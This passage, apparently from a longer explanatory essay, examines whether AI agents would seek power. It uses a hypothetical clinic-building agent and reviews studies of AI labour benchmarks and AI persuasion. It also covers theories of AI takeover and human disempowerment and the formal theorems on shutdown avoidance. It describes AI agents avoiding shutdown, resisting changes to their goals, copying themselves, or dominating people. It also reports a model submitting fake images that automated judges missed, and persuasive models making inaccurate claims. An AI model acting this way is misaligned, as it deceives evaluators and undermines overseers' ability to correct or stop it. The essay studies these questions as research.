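The agent has to pay for computing and correct its own mistakes. It also loses a possible ally, since an architect with a contract would probably have spoken up for the clinic at the council meeting. In many places, a licensed professional still has to sign the plans, even if the agent drew them.

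The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measure of how much paid work AI systems can do unaided. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. The projects range from architecture and product design to data analysis and video. Each includes the client's instructions, any files needed, and the professional's finished work. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $630. Human evaluators compare the AI system's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

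By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 16.1%, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 came second with 8.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 third with 6.3%. The top score had risen more than sixfold in under nine months.

The test setup changed along with the models. In the July tests, a second AI agent inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would, and sent it back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on a project, while the other models could spend $50. An agent trying to get a clinic built could use the same methods, so the gains from them are also evidence of what such an agent could do.

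Even so, Fable 5 failed on more than four in five projects. Suppose the clinic needs architectural drawings, a cost estimate and a promotional video, each as hard as a typical project in the index. If the three succeed or fail independently, an agent with Fable 5's success rate has about a 0.4% chance of getting them all right (0.161 × 0.161 × 0.161). Doubling the success rate would make that chance eight times as high. The agent could hire people to redo the failures, but it would first have to identify them. 新智元 reported that automated judges overestimated GPT-5.5's score by a factor of nearly three. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model and checking its geometry.

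Tests at the research organisation Epoch AI had similar results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems tasks that staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models scored 65% on average. Hong (2026) then tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

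The Remote Labor Index also leaves out much of what makes the clinic difficult. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, projects that require interaction with other people, and work whose results take time to appear. An agent could produce every document the clinic needs and still have no builders, nurses or planning permission. Automation can reduce the number of people whose help the agent needs, but the agent still needs the consent of the rest.

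### Persuasion

Persuasion changes what people choose, so the agent doesn't have to replace them or offer them anything. Some councillors who oppose the clinic may believe it would bring too much traffic. If the agent convinces them otherwise, it may win their votes without promising a pharmacy or a bus stop.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion by language models, run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. The experiments covered 707 political issues and included 76,977 British adults, who each talked with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. On average, the conversation moved them 9.4 points further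 toward the model's side than the control group moved.

The models were most persuasive when told to use plenty of facts and evidence. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The emphasis on facts made some models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under these instructions, compared with 78% under others. The false claims don't seem to explain its success, since another model became no more persuasive when told to make up information.

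*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, using 18,978 text conversations. The best human persuaders could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a conversation about a neutral topic.

| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift (points) |
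|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | Chose the issues and researched them for about 8 hours | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 |
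| AI systems | Instructions to use facts and evidence | About 13 |

The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been speed. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the systems to short messages at human speed, the systems only tied with the coached debaters. This suggests that they weren't much better at choosing what to say in a short message, but could say far more in the same conversation. A busy councillor who reads only the first paragraph of an email would give the clinic agent little chance to use this advantage.

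The effects also fade. When the researchers contacted 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If the council votes a year after the agent's campaign, most of the benefit may be gone.

The agent also needs to get people to act. In one experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two studies with 14,779 people in total, a conversation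 with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much a conversation changed people's opinions and how much it increased petition signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. The clinic agent might therefore use traffic data to win over opponents, and help supporters plan when and how they will write to the council.

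Access to people may limit the agent more than its skill does. In the contest with human experts, 48% of the people who began as opponents said they supported the position after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Suppose 5,000 residents oppose the clinic and 5% of them are willing to talk about it for 14 minutes. If the same rates applied, the AI would win over about 120 of those 250 people, at least for a while, although some would have changed their minds anyway. A human campaign that got 500 people to talk would win over between 120 and 170. The participants in all these experiments were paid volunteers, whereas few residents will want to argue with a chatbot about planning permission.

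An agent that lies to persuade people may lose their trust if they catch it. But participants in the contest with experts were bad at noticing false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. They also note that friends or doctors may be more persuasive than strangers, because an existing relationship can make a message much more effective.

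### When does one agent's influence reduce another's?

The councillors still have their votes after the agent has persuaded them, and the architect still has the same skills. Whether they have less power depends partly on what they want. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats power as the ability to influence which outcomes occur, and uses an example to show that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. Some friends are ordering a pizza together. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would defer. Each friend can therefore get any pizza, so they all have absolute power over the order at once.

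This works only because the friends would give way. Tarsney says that power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. If everyone in the town wants the clinic or will gladly accept it, the agent can become better at getting it built without taking power from anyone. But if some residents want to keep the site as a park and won't back down, the agent can be sure of getting the clinic built there only if they can't prevent it.

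Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and so gain power-to, but patients gain it too. Illegitimate power over someone, by contrast, always takes power from that person. The instrumental convergence thesis is about power-to, which one party can gain without another losing it. To conclude that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it would therefore be to confuse power-to with power-over.

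Bales thinks there are better arguments for the same conclusion, but they depend on which kind of loss is in question:

- Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. The clinic agent would dominate a councillor if it used blackmail to get a vote.
- Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build good lives for themselves, for example by finding food, shelter and friends. This could happen to some residents if the agent bought up all the cheap housing in town.
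- Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. On a small scale, AI systems might decide everything that the town builds while its residents go on living comfortably.

An agent can have power over people without dominating them. A good basketball coach controls a team's training with the players' consent and for their benefit. An AI system that pays people well to serve its own goals is a less clear case. On one view, the system dominates these workers unless it uses its power for their benefit. On another, it doesn't dominate them as long as they benefit, even if that isn't its aim.

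Bales suggests that an AI system might seek power over people to use their labour or to prevent them from interfering. These reasons apply only if the system is strong enough to control people but could still benefit from their work or be hindered by their resistance. Bales calls this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone" and isn't sure that it exists. Automation could take a system beyond it. If the clinic agent had robots that could do all the building, it would have no reason to control the builders, but it would also have one less reason to treat them well.

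Even a system within this range might do better by trading with people. Countries often get more from each other through trade than through war, and people who came under attack could retaliate with their own AI systems. This doesn't settle whether the risks of attacking would outweigh the possible gains. Economic pressure and manipulation can also give one party power over another without force, though Bales thinks the argument then becomes more complicated.

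AI systems could also disempower people without controlling them, by using up things they need. How likely this is depends largely on the scope of the systems' goals. An agent that wants to build one clinic needs only one plot of land, but an agent that wants as many clinics as possible, for as long as possible, would compete with people for every plot. Bales also imagines AI systems that leave humans most of Earth's resources and take the rest of the galaxy. People could still live well, but they would have no say in most of what civilisation did.

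The agent that does the persuading or the work may not gain the influence. If the clinic agent wins the vote, the charity that gave it the task gets what it wanted and can give it another task. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could strengthen rich organisations that can afford the best systems, or the companies that supply those systems and decide which positions they will argue for. If the technology becomes cheap, it could instead help small charities compete with richer rivals. Power could shift between people in any of these ways without an AI system having ambitions of its own.

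Bales concludes that the case for radical human disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are far more capable than people and pursue very broad goals without limit. The case is much weaker without those assumptions, and Bales considers the existing arguments for them speculative. Bales mentions, but mostly sets aside, the possibility that many systems with narrow goals could together do what none of them would do alone. For example, one agent that takes a plot for a clinic barely changes the town, but several hundred agents with equally modest projects could use up most of the land and fill the council's agenda. The residents might then have little say over their town, even though no agent had tried to take it from them.

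## What do the theorems about reward-maximising agents prove?

Yudkowsky and Sharadin disagree about how many of an agent's possible goals would give it a use for great power. Some researchers have tried to answer this kind of question mathematically, by describing a simple world and working out what an agent would do in it under each of many different goals. The best-known results come from Turner and colleagues, who proved that in certain worlds, an agent that always takes the best action for its goal will avoid shutdown under most of the goals it could have. A small example can show how they count goals, but it is much less clear what the count implies about the AI systems people build.

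### A robot with four places to stop

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that makes one choice after another. At each step the agent is in one of a finite number of states and chooses an action, which takes it to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

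A simple example is a robot that starts at its charging dock. It can switch itself off permanently, or it can go into the hall and from there to the kitchen, the library or the workshop, where it stays for good. The model has six states, four of which are end states: off, kitchen, library and workshop.

A reward function gives each state a number, which the robot collects as reward at every step it spends there. Later rewards are discounted, with each step given a fraction γ of the weight of the step before. An optimal policy earns the highest possible discounted total.

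Suppose the robot's reward per step is 0.9 in the kitchen, 0.6 when switched off, 0.4 in the library, 0.3 in the workshop, and 0 in the dock and hall. If γ is 0.9, switching off earns 0.6 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5.4. The kitchen takes one step longer to reach but earns 0.9 × (0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 7.29, so the robot goes there. If γ is 0.5, switching off earns 0.6 and the kitchen earns 0.45, so the robot switches itself off. When γ is close to 1, the delay hardly matters, and the robot goes to the end state with the highest reward.

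### How much power does a state give?

Turner and colleagues measure the power an agent has in state s with this formula:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from s under one particular reward function. R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and cannot change it. E is an average over many reward functions, because Turner and colleagues think of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The fraction at the front converts a total over all future steps into an amount per step. Without it, the totals would grow indefinitely as γ approached 1.

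Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Once the robot is off, it gets that one state's reward forever, so its power is the average of one random number, 1/2. In the hall, it can choose the best of three rooms. The highest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1), so its power there is 3/4.

The formula assumes that the agent follows the best possible policy, even if the agent doesn't know what that policy is. It therefore oddly implies that everyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, since some policy picks the winning ticket. So Turner and colleagues also define a version of power that uses the best policy the agent knows. In their example, an agent has five possible end states, two of which it can reach only by finding one of two special actions among an astronomical number of useless ones. With the same random rewards,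 the agent's power is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it has learned to reach the three easy end states, and 5/6 if it can reach all five. The agent gains power just by learning about its world, which fits Bostrom's claim that better thinking is useful for most goals.

A state's power also depends on which reward functions go into the average. If they all reward only being off, the off state has the most power. In a formal analysis, Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but warns that the claim may predict little because an agent's options can't always be clearly ranked by power.

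### What does "most reward functions" mean?

Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by considering every way of permuting any given reward function's numbers among the states. There are 24 ways to assign 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 to the robot's four end states. The off state gets the highest number in 6 of them, since there are 6 ways to arrange the remaining three numbers among the rooms. In the other 18, a room is best. If γ is close enough to 1, the robot therefore avoids shutdown in three quarters of the permutations, as it would with any other four distinct numbers.

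The theorems permute the rewards of all the states, including the dock and the hall, which gives 720 permutations here. A patient robot spends almost no time in the dock or the hall, so shutdown is still best in the same proportion of cases, 180 of the 720.

Turner and colleagues compare the procedure to a vote in which each permutation has one vote. Something holds for "most" reward functions if it never loses the vote, whatever numbers you start with. A tie is enough, so this condition is weaker than it sounds, but they also prove that the larger set of options can win outright when it contains something useful that the smaller set lacks. "Most" in this sense doesn't mean most of the reward functions that engineers would be likely to write, and they acknowledge that some permutations may be much more likely than others in practice.

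### Keeping options open and avoiding shutdown

Suppose the dock also leads to a second hall, on the east side of the building, with only a bathroom and a cupboard. The original hall, on the west side, still has three rooms. We can pair the east hall with the west hall, the bathroom with the kitchen, and the cupboard with the library. If the robot does better by going east under some reward function, swapping the rewards within each pair produces another reward function under which it does better by going west. The workshop has no partner, but having it as an extra option can only make going west more attractive. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so going east is better under at most half of them.

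Two of the theorems generalise this argument, and both hold for every value of γ:

- States with more options have more power. If everything the agent could do from one state has a counterpart in what it could do from another, after a swap like this one, then the other state has at least as much power for most reward functions.
- Keeping options open tends to be optimal. If two actions lead to separate parts of the world, and one part contains a copy of the other in this sense, then entering the larger part is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions.

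These theorems require an exact match, including in timing. They don't cover the robot's choice between the hall and switching off, because the robot can switch off immediately but must pass through the hall before it can settle in a room. With γ at 0.5, that one-step delay was enough to change its decision.

Turner and colleagues apply a third theorem, which they call their main result, to shutdown. It concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, the limiting case as γ approaches 1. That average depends only on the state where the agent ends up staying or the loop it ends up repeating, not on how it got there. Under most reward functions, the agent won't settle in a particular state if it could settle in several others. A robot might still pause in the middle of a room, since it can leave again. But models often represent shutdown as a state with no way out,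 so an agent that would do better elsewhere has to avoid it completely.

Pac-Man is a larger example. If a ghost is about to catch Pac-Man on the left, going left leads to a single "game over" screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible loops. Staying alive is therefore best for most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring system. Keeping options open can make an agent careful as well as hard to switch off. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot in a room with a vase would tend not to smash it immediately, because a broken vase leaves fewer options.

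It isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek power. Turner and colleagues describe a world in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the move to the less powerful state is optimal with probability 2/3. The more powerful state gives access to an extra destination, but going through it is a detour for an agent that wants one of the other two destinations. Similarly, a hub airport has more flights, but most people won't change planes there if they can fly direct.

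The theorems cover finite worlds in which the agent can always see what state it is in and acts perfectly. Turner and colleagues go further when they discuss real AI, conjecturing that when γ is near 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power, and that they don't yet formally understand when one agent's power-seeking would disempower others.

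### Agents that don't act perfectly

A sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), drops the assumption that agents act optimally. It covers any procedure that makes decisions based on parameters someone sets, such as a utility function or a training reward. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it chooses the first set, permuting the parameters can make it choose the second.

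Their simplest example gives Pac-Man three possible outcomes: die now, eat a cherry, or eat an apple. The table compares four ways of choosing.

| How Pac-Man chooses | Retargetable from death to fruit? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the outcome with the highest utility | Yes | Survives in 4 of 6 permutations |
| Picks an outcome at random | Yes | Survives with probability 2/3, whatever the utilities |
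| Dies if a setting from 1 to 6 is 1, otherwise survives | Yes | Survives under 5 of 6 settings |
| Always dies | No | Never survives |

Turner and Tadepalli also quantify the tendency. If every setting that leads to death corresponds to n different settings that lead to survival, with no overlap between them, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. For the utility-maximising Pac-Man, n is 2. In a game with a thousand other endings for every death, n could be a thousand.

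The random chooser shows how little "seeking power" means here. It has no preference for staying alive and survives only because there are more ways to survive than to die. The theorem proves how often certain outcomes occur across settings, and any claim about the agent's motives needs a further argument.

The result also depends heavily on what the settings control. Suppose the agent is in the first room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* instead of Pac-Man's world. It has five actions (up, down, left, right and jump), and we assume that all except down are fatal. If rewards are attached to the actions and the agent picks the action with the highest reward, it will choose a fatal one in four fifths of the permutations. If the rewards are attached to later outcomes instead, it will usually go down, because it must be alive to reach nearly all of them. Turner and Tadepalli regard an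 agent that is retargetable only over actions as less worrying but also less useful.

They use the same game to argue that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. DQN, a 2015 algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of reward could make it leave. Suppose another algorithm can explore a few rooms further, and there is a key in the first room and a sword in a later one. If the agent stays for the key because keys are worth more, swapping the two rewards will make it leave to get the sword. Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that explores much better, should be retargetable across an even wider range of outcomes.

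Turner and Tadepalli speculate from this that sufficiently advanced training would produce agents that seek power in the real world under most reward settings. They list cases where the worry wouldn't apply, such as an agent whose interests match ours or a decision procedure that isn't retargetable. The speculation also assumes that different training rewards would give an agent different internal goals. Training uses reward to adjust a neural network, which needn't end up aiming at reward itself. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár later adapted the theory to trained agents, but the 2022 theorem doesn't establish which goals training would produce.

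### An earlier model with resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, had already modelled resources directly, which none of these theorems does. They divide the universe into regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's final state. At every step, the agent can spend resources in a region, and its actions there may use up resources or produce new ones.

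Suppose an agent wants to build a tall tower on Earth and doesn't care what happens on the Moon. It could use 10 units of energy to build solar panels on the Moon that would eventually return 15 units. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan like this a "cheap lunch" if it returns at least as much as it uses and draws only on resources that the agent's other plans leave idle. They prove that adding a cheap lunch in a region the agent is indifferent to never makes the agent worse off. If the extra 5 units would allow a taller tower, the agent will strictly prefer to build the panels.

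If people live on the Moon, this agent won't leave them alone unless its utility function includes the state of the Moon. Even then, they might not be safe, because taking their resources could gain the agent more utility on Earth than it loses on the Moon. It will trade with them only while trade brings in more resources than taking what they have. If they can fight back effectively, an attack might no longer gain the agent more resources than it uses.

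Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems aren't mathematically difficult and will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. They also acknowledge that real regions aren't independent of each other in the way their model assumes. The model does make clear its assumption that resources are never a burden, because the agent can always leave them unused.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the model's alarming conclusion comes from a trade-off built into the agent's values. An agent that gives no weight to people will sacrifice them for any gain elsewhere, but the dispute is about whether AI systems will have such values. The model is more useful against the view that a machine would have to hate people to harm them, because in the model indifference is enough.

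### Is avoiding shutdown a step toward taking power?

In the 2026 paper that separates Goal Realization from Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, Thorstad raises three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorems. One is "premise shifting". The argument for catastrophe needs many agents to seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose its own, but the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. The robot, for example, goes to the kitchen instead of switching itself off, but it doesn't lock anyone else out of the kitchen. Shutdown avoidance would help to explain why people couldn't switch off an agent that was already trying to disempower humanity, but it gives no reason to think that the agent would try in the first place.

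Turner and colleagues' conjecture about resources is supposed to close this gap. Thorstad considers two ways to defend it. One is to argue that an agent would need as many resources as possible to keep its options open. But disempowering people could also remove options, because it would leave fewer agents to deal with, and an agent could value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The other is to define power as being in a good position to achieve one's goals. On that definition, as on the similar one Gallow considers, an agent could gain power without people losing any.

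The best reply is that shutdown avoidance matters even if the agent has no plan to take over. Engineers rely on the off switch to protect against undiscovered mistakes in a system's goals. If a system with a slightly wrong goal won't let them use the switch, they lose some power over it and can't correct the goal. The system could then have a reason to gather resources, as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model.

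The reply shows why the theorems would matter for safety if they applied to real systems, but it doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. A system might avoid shutdown by copying itself to another computer or persuading one engineer to wait. We would have to assume that such smaller measures wouldn't be enough, and that the system cared too little about people for their loss to matter to it, to conclude that it would disempower everyone.

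### The Dreamland problem

Thorstad next objects that the threat in the theorems seems too easy to remove. Suppose the engineers replace the robot's off state with Dreamland, a network of states that the robot can move between freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. The table shows what happens as Dreamland grows, with γ near 1, random rewards as before, and the same three rooms outside.

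| States in Dreamland | Chance that the best end state is in Dreamland | Power in Dreamland | Power in the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary shutdown) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 5/8 | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| 27 | 9/10 | 27/28 | 3/4 |

With five states, Dreamland contains the best end state 5 times in 8, so the robot usually goes there. Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with an awkward choice. If they accept the result, they must also accept that engineers can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If they answer that a sophisticated agent would regard counting sheep and counting goats as much the same, they can no longer draw conclusions from the number of states, since ordinary shutdown counted as one state only because of how someone set up the model.

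Defenders should probably choose the second answer and count only differences that goals are likely to be about. If all five dream states must have the same reward, Dreamland is again best in only a quarter of the permutations. Turner and Tadepalli do something similar in part of their analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge*, by making the reward depend only on which items the agent is carrying. Two screens that look different then have the same reward if the agent is carrying the same items in both.

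The shutdown result can still hold after this change if the outside world varies in more ways that matter to goals than Dreamland does. That seems plausible for the jobs people want machines to do, such as delivering parcels or curing diseases, which an agent can't do while asleep. But this is an assumption about goals, and the result depends largely on it. Omohundro's simpler argument about the chess robot already relies on the same assumption.

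Dreamland also wouldn't be an easy fix in practice. A robot that preferred Dreamland to its job would go there at the start of every shift, so engineers would have to make it appealing only when they wanted the robot to stop. The model makes Dreamland permanent by definition, but a real one would run on a computer that somebody could unplug, so a robot that preferred to be there might have a reason to protect the computer.

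### Do permuted rewards matter for a real agent?

Finally, Thorstad objects to the counting itself. An agent acts on the values it has, and the permutations of those values belong to other possible agents. If our robot's reward is highest when it is off, it will switch itself off, and the 18 permutations that favour a room have no effect on it. The theorems are worrying only if the robot could easily have ended up with one of those other reward functions, for example if its training had gone slightly differently.

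Thorstad gives the example of meeting an old lady who needs to cross the street. He could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping comes out best in only 6 of the 24 ways of assigning these values to the four actions, just as shutdown did for the robot. But that doesn't mean he was likely to commit a crime, and thinking of more crimes wouldn't make him more likely to commit one. He expects that a superintelligent system with reasonable training data and a reasonable ability to learn about morality would reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

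Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They present the count as a guide for someone who knows nothing about how an agent got its reward function, and they agree that we know something, because designers usually try to specify a good one. They answer that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

This reply is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion depend on how designers succeed and fail. Suppose they make the robot prefer shutdown at the right time in 90% of cases, and the rewards are in a random order in the other 10%. The robot then resists shutdown in 7.5% of cases (three quarters of the 10%), compared with 75% if all the rewards were random. Actual failures probably wouldn't be random. A designer might reward a robot slightly too much for finishing its work, which could make it resist shutdown far more often than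 the count would lead us to expect, or might overvalue something that has no effect on shutdown. Neither mistake is much like swapping the values of helping and robbing someone.

The same problem affects other arguments that count possibilities. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, discusses a neural network trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are vastly more ways to match those examples and get most other sums wrong than to match them and add correctly. If training picked among these ways at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new sums, but such networks do learn to add. Counting the possibilities gives the wrong answer because training strongly favours some of them.

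Turner has also become much more critical of applying the theorems to AI risk. In a May 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post that explains the theorems, Turner called the narrow claims correct but practically irrelevant to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to have the goals we intend. Turner went further in the 2024 essay, calling both power-seeking papers examples of irrelevant counting arguments and regretting the thousands of hours spent on the theorems, but did not withdraw the proofs. Turner objects that people expected trained systems to maximise reward as the agents in the theorems do, when reward mainly determines how strongly training adjusts a network.

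The essay is about language models that nobody has trained to pursue goals on their own, not systems that developers deliberately train to do so. Turner still worries about people who build agents and give them large projects, and about companies that hand over economic decisions to machines because their competitors do.

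## Would an agent with randomly chosen goals prefer power?

The theorems about reward-maximising agents rely on counting how many ways of rearranging an agent's rewards favour keeping options open. Gallow and Tarsney drop the assumption that the agent collects rewards step by step. They imagine picking its goals at random and work out which choices it would probably make. Gallow finds a few biases in those choices but denies that they amount to seeking power, while Tarsney is more sympathetic to the instrumental convergence thesis. They disagree largely because they make different assumptions about what an agent can care about.

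### Why pick goals at random?

If the orthogonality thesis is right, we can infer almost nothing about a machine's goals from its intelligence. We could ask whether power would be useful for the goals that occur to us, such as making paperclips, but those goals are a biased sample, and Gallow thinks this method projects human-like desires onto an alien mind. Choosing goals at random is supposed to avoid the bias. The randomness represents our ignorance of the machine's actual goals, much as a card player treats every unseen card as equally likely to come next, although the order of the deck is already fixed.

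There is more than one way to set up such a draw. Gallow describes an agent's desires by giving a number to each "world", meaning a complete way that things could turn out, with higher numbers for worlds the agent likes better. He makes three assumptions about these numbers:

- Every world has the same average value across the draw.
- A value above the average is as likely as a value equally far below it.
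- The values are independent, so learning how much the agent likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

For some results, Gallow also assumes that the values follow a bell curve with the same spread for every world.

Tarsney instead draws utilities between 0 and 1 for a finite list of final outcomes, and assumes less about how they are drawn; they needn't be independent, for example. Swapping utilities between outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely, no range of assignments is ruled out in advance, and there is no chance that the agent will be indifferent between all the outcomes. Tarsney counts something as a convergent instrumental goal only if the result holds for every way of drawing utilities that meets these conditions.

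Both authors assume that the agent maximises expected utility, and both have to specify the decision it faces. Gallow knows of a natural way to assign probabilities to the desires an agent might have, but not to all the decisions it might face, so a bias that appears in one decision may be absent from another.

### One-off choices

Gallow proves that an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts with different expected consequences. For example, half of the possible agents would prefer dancing to seizing a power station.

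This is because every set of desires has a mirror image. If a world is three points above average in one set, it is three points below average in the other. The two sets always lead to opposite preferences between the two acts, and Gallow's assumptions make both sets equally likely.

With three or more acts, the chances can be unequal. In Gallow's illustration, the agent has about a 38% chance of choosing the first act, 33% for the second and 29% for the third. These chances would arise if the first act had a certain outcome, the second had two equally likely outcomes, and the third had four. Expected utility is an average, and an average of four random numbers tends to be closer to the middle than a single random number. The act with the certain outcome is therefore the most likely to be the best of the three, and also the most likely to be the worst.

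Gallow scores how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each outcome, adding the squares and taking the square root. The score is 1 for the certain act, about 0.71 for the act with two outcomes, and 0.5 for the act with four. If the values follow a bell curve, raising an act's score while the other acts' scores stay the same makes the agent more likely to choose it.

An agent with n acts to choose from also has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of choosing any given one, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. If an act leaves so much to chance that its expected utility is almost exactly average, it will be the best only if all the other n − 1 acts turn out to be below average, and each has a 50% chance of that. The minimum shrinks quickly as the number of acts grows, and is less than 0.1% with 11 acts.

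The results for three or more acts apply to what Gallow calls "grand world" decisions, in which a description of the world includes what the agent did, so agents can care about their acts as well as the outcomes. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might dislike interrupting its calculations to take over the world. If agents could care only about outcomes, some acts would never be the unique best choice. Someone who can have any of ten prizes for certain has no reason to prefer a random draw from the same ten, unless they enjoy surprises.

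Gallow sees no reason to think that gaining power generally leaves less to chance. New technology can have unpredictable effects, and an agent may not know what it will choose once it becomes more intelligent. If the agent is very disruptive, keeping it alive may even make the future harder to predict.

Gallow points out that a plan to get rid of people could leave a great deal to chance, because its success could depend on how they responded at every stage. So the agent might have no bias toward such a plan, even though a world without people might seem more predictable. If it did have a bias, extermination could still be very unlikely. If you ask Gallow for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he probably won't say either.

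### Choices that lead to further choices

The main reason to want power is to be able to do more later, and a one-off choice leaves this out. Gallow therefore also considers decisions with several steps, made by two kinds of agent. A resolute agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose later and takes that into account now. Suppose Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will make him want to steer onto the rocks. A resolute Ulysses can plan to sail past and then do so, while a sophisticated Ulysses expects to give in, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast.

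In one of Gallow's examples, an agent sees a different prize on each of five days. It can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. A resolute agent chooses among five plans, four of which start with waiting. A sophisticated agent compares the first prize with the best of the other four. If the values of the prizes all come from the same distribution, both agents have a four in five chance of waiting on the first day. Turner and colleagues' agents tend to avoid shutdown for a similar reason.

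The same reasoning leads to a bias toward keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires or adopt new ones, and will then choose between two prizes, A and B. The new desires would make it choose A. The agent can therefore end up with A and its old desires, B and its old desires, or A and the new desires. If the values of these three worlds come from the same distribution, each is best a third of the time, so the agent keeps its desires two-thirds of the time. Gallow expects this to carry over to many other decisions, and accepts that such an agent may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change its desires.

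He denies that a bias toward having more choices is a bias toward survival, and illustrates this with a game of Russian roulette. The agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while all the others start with a round of roulette. If desires follow a bell curve, a resolute agent is therefore much more likely to play than to take the safe option. A sophisticated agent is also biased toward playing, but less strongly.

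In the example, the safe option ends the game, so the agent survives but has no more choices to make. In ordinary life, an agent that stays alive usually faces many more decisions, and dying prevents them all. Gallow is right that survival doesn't always bring more choices, but it probably does in most situations where someone threatens to switch a machine off. His similar point about people is more convincing. Dealing with others forces an agent to make decisions, so a future without people might contain fewer choices, and a bias toward more choices wouldn't clearly favour getting rid of them.

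### Why independence makes tools useless

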